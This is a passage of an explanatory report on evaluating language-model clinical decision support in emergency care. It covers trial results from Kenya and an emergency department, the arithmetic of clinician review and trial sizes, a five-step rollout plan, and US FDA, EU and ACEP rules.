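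In a later Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, many clinicians did not respond adequately to the model's red alerts, which flagged clinicians' notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so many clinicians who partly followed the advice must have omitted something important.

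Doctors outside these clinics also underuse good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI model outperformed most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the cases it is confident about, leave the rest to clinicians, and offer help only when the clinician is unsure. This would work badly in an emergency department if its doctors were confident and wrong, like Baker's doctor, who was sure enough to send him home.

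### Reviewing every discharge

Review can also make decisions worse, because doctors sometimes overrule a model that is right. Let m be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that doctors correct, and o the share of its right decisions that they wrongly overrule. Review improves accuracy only if

m × c > (1 − m) × o

Suppose doctors correct 65% of a model's errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its right decisions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, their review prevents 65 errors per 1,000 decisions and adds 18. If it is wrong 2% of the time, review prevents 13 errors and adds about 20, so it does more harm than good to accuracy. This is one reason to take seriously the forecast by Emanuel and colleagues in *JAMA*, summarized by Epocrates, that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or physician-controlled hybrids at five cognitive medical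 tasks.

The calculation counts all errors equally, though, and a hospital can choose which decisions to review. Suppose a senior doctor had to approve every discharge and could override the decision only by keeping the patient longer. A wrong override would occupy a bed for some hours, while a right one might save a life. The hospital could then accept more wrong overrides than the calculation allows, as long as the extra patients did not fill the department.

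Such a review would also take eight and a half hours of a senior doctor's time each day in a department that sent home 170 patients a day, at three minutes per patient. The department could limit the review to complaints that can have dangerous causes, such as chest pain, and require the reviewer to record which of those causes had been excluded and by what test. In Baker's case, a reviewer filling in that record would have seen that nobody had taken a second troponin sample, but one who only had to approve "chest pain, unspecified" could have missed it.

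The evidence for this design is indirect. In the hospital cases that Chen and colleagues replayed, unsafe decisions were most common at the last stage before discharge. Chen's team suggests that hospitals could use such findings to restrict unsupervised discharge planning, but neither they nor the teams led by Everett and Qazi tested a compulsory review. A hospital could test one by mixing old cases like Baker's into the reviewers' work and counting how many of those discharges the reviewers stopped.

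## What has live use shown, and what must come before deployment?

Researchers have rarely let a language model advise doctors during real emergency visits, and no published trial appears to have shown that such advice reduces harm. In a 2026 trial in an emergency department, doctors opened the tool less often over time. A larger randomized trial in Kenyan clinics found no significant difference in how patients fared, and it excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment. A hospital that wants to use a model therefore has to gather much of the evidence itself.

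### From old records to live patients

Only one of the 46 papers in the August 2026 survey by Srirag and colleagues collected its data alongside live care. In that study, adding short videos of patients at triage to the usual triage data improved predictions of who would need admission. A video shows some of what a nurse notices at a glance but written notes leave out. But the study tested predictions and did not give doctors a tool to use.

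The nearest thing to a deployment in the survey was MTDiag, a diagnosis system that runs on an online consultation website. Nineteen of the 46 papers described methods that might transfer to emergency care but that nobody had evaluated there. Only 11 of the 46 added human judgement to their automatic scores. The survey seems to draw mainly on computer science, so it may have missed trials in medical journals.

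### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Researchers tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built from several language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but chance could explain the difference.

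The safety results are reassuring, but the samples are too small to rule out much. With one bad output in a sample of 100, the true rate of bad outputs could still be about 5%. If half of the patients were in the unit with the tool, that group had roughly 570 people, and seeing no harm among them is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 190, or about 0.5%. That is higher than the 0.3% of emergency patients who, by a disputed AHRQ estimate, die or suffer permanent disability from a diagnostic error in ordinary care.

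Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four-week study. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, because the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later. But tiredness within a shift can't explain a decline over four weeks unless the shifts were getting longer. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors decided that the advice was seldom worth the time. They kept using it for some tasks, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

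Uptake was similarly mixed in a pilot at another hospital. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that, of 28 senior doctors given a model that could search their patients' documents, 18 used it daily over a month and five gave up after trying it. The doctors came from nine specialties, including emergency medicine. Active users averaged 2.3 conversations a day, far fewer than the number of patients an emergency doctor sees in a shift. The researchers collected no data on patient outcomes.

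### Faster triage without a language model

The strongest evidence that AI can change how an emergency department runs comes from a triage tool that Andrew Taylor and his colleagues studied in three departments of one American health system. The tool is not a language model, as Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* also points out. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), it uses machine learning on each hospital's own data to estimate the risks of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission. The inputs include age, vital signs, the complaint and known medical problems. The tool recommends an urgency level with a short explanation, and the nurse decides.

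| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

Assigning more patients to the least urgent levels speeds up a department, but it is safe only if those patients can safely wait. Jikguard reports that nurses using the tool also became better at recognizing patients who needed surgery or intensive care. This finding is more plausible because the tool learned from patients' later outcomes rather than from nurses' ratings.

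The study compared each department before and after it launched the tool. The launches ran from May 2021 to April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool.

Levin and colleagues, whose affiliations include two diagnostics companies, also estimated what such a tool is worth. In a crowded department, a 5% gain in efficiency would be worth $66.02 per visit if most of the hospital's costs are fixed, but $4.69 if costs rise with every visit. By the higher estimate, a hospital could profit from buying a triage tool without learning anything about missed diagnoses.

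### Nine thousand patients in Kenya

Clinicians at Penda Health had adopted, at least in part, 67 of GPT-4o's 115 harmful recommendations. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a GPT-4o tool between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant any of several bad outcomes within 14 days, as judged by experts.

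| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. The two results probably differ because the clinics were not equally represented in the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. If failures were more common at that clinic regardless of the tool, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

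The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The interval for deaths and admissions combined runs from 70% lower odds to 94% higher. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

Little of this applies directly to an emergency department. The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilization or referral, so it might well have excluded a man with Baker's chest pain. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and only 136 of the 9,347 were over 55, so there must have been few heart attacks for the tool to catch or miss. Clinical officers also have less training than emergency physicians, so a model may have more room to help them.

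The relation between clinicians' notes and patients' outcomes is more likely to carry over. When experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, the odds that the clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians saw an earlier version as an aid that made them more thorough and left them in charge. But better recorded diagnoses did not produce a clear fall in treatment failures, so a hospital shouldn't treat better notes as proof of safer care.

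The tool's way of delivering advice may also be worth copying. It analysed clinicians' notes automatically as they typed, whereas the earlier version required them to press a button. Automatic analysis might have helped the doctors who stopped opening SHAKED, though a stream of unrequested advice can annoy busy people so much that they ignore all of it.

### Five steps for a hospital

A hospital can gather the evidence it needs in stages, each exposing patients to more risk than the last. Before each stage begins, the hospital should write down which results would stop the rollout, because a team that wants the tool will be tempted to excuse its misses afterwards.

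| Step | What it can show that a benchmark can't | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Test on local records | Whether the model recognizes emergencies among this hospital's patients | More missed emergencies than the agreed limit |
| Silent running | Whether it works on records as they arrive, and catches what the doctors here miss | Late answers, or many false alarms for few extra catches |
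| Supervised use | Whether staff read its advice, use the good and reject the bad | Harmful advice reaching patients, or staff ignoring the tool |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients fare better than without it | More harm with the tool, or too much uncertainty to exclude it |
| Continuing monitoring | Whether the benefit lasts | More misses, or an untested change to the model |

A hospital that tests a model on its own records has to allow for chance when it sets a limit on missed emergencies. Checking that the model catches at least 99% of heart attacks takes 300 cases. A model that just met that standard would miss three on average and seven or more only about 3% of the time, so the hospital should end the test at seven misses. If the model missed between one and six, the hospital would need more cases.

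In **silent running**, the model analyses current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its answers. Researchers at National Taiwan University Hospital tested a triage system this way on almost 6,500 patients before its launch in 2022. *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients* reports that admissions and lengths of stay differed considerably from those in the earlier test data. That system was not a language model, but any model's live patients can differ from those in its test data.

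Silent running can also show whether the model and the staff make different mistakes. At seven Mount Sinai hospitals, researchers compared a machine-learning model's forecasts of admission with those of more than 500 nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits. Combining the nurses' forecasts with the model's was not significantly more accurate than using the model alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. For diagnosis, the hospital would want to know how many of the heart-attack patients its doctors sent home had been flagged by the model.

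Published examples with language models are much smaller. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* covered 32 people who received usual care in early 2024. ChatGPT-4 tended to recommend admission and more tests. A study of that size can reveal this tendency but is too small to measure how often a model misses an emergency.

Withholding the model's warnings raises an ethical problem. If the model had flagged Baker's heart attack as he left, few people would defend keeping that warning secret. A hospital could have a doctor outside the treating team check the most serious warnings within the hour and call patients back when necessary. This would weaken the comparison with ordinary care, but that seems acceptable.

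During supervised use, when doctors can see the tool's advice, the hospital has to count how often they read it as well as how often they follow it. Suppose a tool alerts doctors to half of the heart attacks they would otherwise miss, but only when they open it. If they open it for 68% of patients, it can prevent 34 of every 100 misses. If they open it for 30%, it can prevent only 15, and fewer still if tired doctors both miss more and open it less. However, frequent use is not a good sign by itself, because automation bias can lead doctors to accept wrong advice.

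**The randomized trial.** Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the tool can measure whether it reduces expected harm. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the tool. If 0.3% of patients suffered serious harm from diagnostic errors and the tool prevented a quarter of it, p₂ would be 0.225% and each group would need about 73,000 patients. Together that is nearly a year's visits to six average American departments, which is expensive but feasible. Return visits are more common and would allow a smaller trial, but many have nothing to do with a missed diagnosis.

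Randomizing individual patients would be awkward, because a doctor who has seen the model's advice on one patient may treat the next patient differently. The Kenyan trial randomized clinicians instead, and an emergency department could randomize whole shifts. Either choice requires more patients than the formula gives. An emergency-department trial also needs a limit on how much extra harm its confidence interval may include. The Kenyan trial had no such limit, and its interval, which reached 94% higher odds of death or admission, would fail any sensible limit.

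After launch, the recorded diagnosis becomes a poor standard for monitoring the model, because doctors see its suggestions before writing their own conclusions. Agreement could rise simply because doctors copy the model. The hospital should count outcomes that the model can't influence so directly, such as heart attacks among patients recently sent home.

Missed diagnoses accumulate slowly. In a department with 300 heart attacks a year, a model whose miss rate rose from 1% to 3% would cause six more misses a year, and the increase might take many months to notice. Rerunning a fixed set of difficult cases after every update would catch some problems within a day. The hospital should also insist on knowing exactly which version of the model it is using. The Kenyan trial, for example, specified the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and its settings.

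Suppliers will replace most models before a long trial is over, and a hospital can't repeat the whole sequence each time. Repeating the first two steps for every new version is a reasonable compromise if staff use it the same way they used the old one. If a hospital switched from using a model for second opinions to having it approve discharges, it would need a new trial, even with the same model.

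### American rules on urgent decisions

US law doesn't prescribe this sequence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but a 2016 law exempts certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version is dated 29 January 2026.

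Software must meet four conditions to be exempt from regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG tracings, and it must work with medical information, such as notes and test results. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

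Many emergency tools would fail the last condition. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The agency adds that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently. A tool that returned one ICD-10 code without explanation, as ER-Reason requires, would fail even if the doctor had plenty of time, because there would be no reasoning to review.

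The FDA's examples leave unclear which diagnostic software it will regulate as a device. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a professional a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. But software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains a device, as does software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury. Software that gives a differential for a man whose chest pain began an hour ago resembles both groups. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth but still didn't define "time critical".

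The exemption also depends on the intended use. A company could market a model for unhurried diagnostic reasoning, but a doctor could still consult it in a crowded department with ten minutes to decide. A tool that counts as a device can still be sold, but it may need FDA clearance or approval first, which gives a hospital some outside evidence to start from.

### European rules and their new dates

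In the European Union, software that helps diagnose individual patients generally needs certification as a medical device. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, Prof. Valmed was the only language-model system for individual clinical decisions that had this certification as of January 2026.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, but those duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. For medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, it is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's summary. The 2024 Act lists emergency patient triage among these stand-alone systems, so a triage tool that didn't count as a medical device would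 face the December 2027 date.

The duties may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. For now, a European hospital buying a diagnostic model has to rely mainly on the model's medical-device certificate and check whether the certified use covers emergencies.

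### What emergency physicians ask for

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other organizations in the specialty agreed on ten principles in July 2026. ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026) reserves authority over patient care for emergency physicians and gives them the main say in choosing and validating AI tools. It requires training before deployment. Trainees should demonstrate that they can reason clinically before they start using AI under supervision.

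The statement also calls for independent validation, monitoring in real use, and tools designed for time-critical work. Earlier reports from an ACEP task force had recommended local validation, according to UW–Madison's *UW physician helps shape national guidance on AI in emergency medicine*. These recommendations fit the five steps well. But the principles don't set a maximum miss rate, a minimum trial size or a result that should make a department switch a tool off. They call for clinicians, vendors and institutions to share accountability for patient outcomes, so a hospital would be wise to agree on those thresholds with its supplier before signing the contract.
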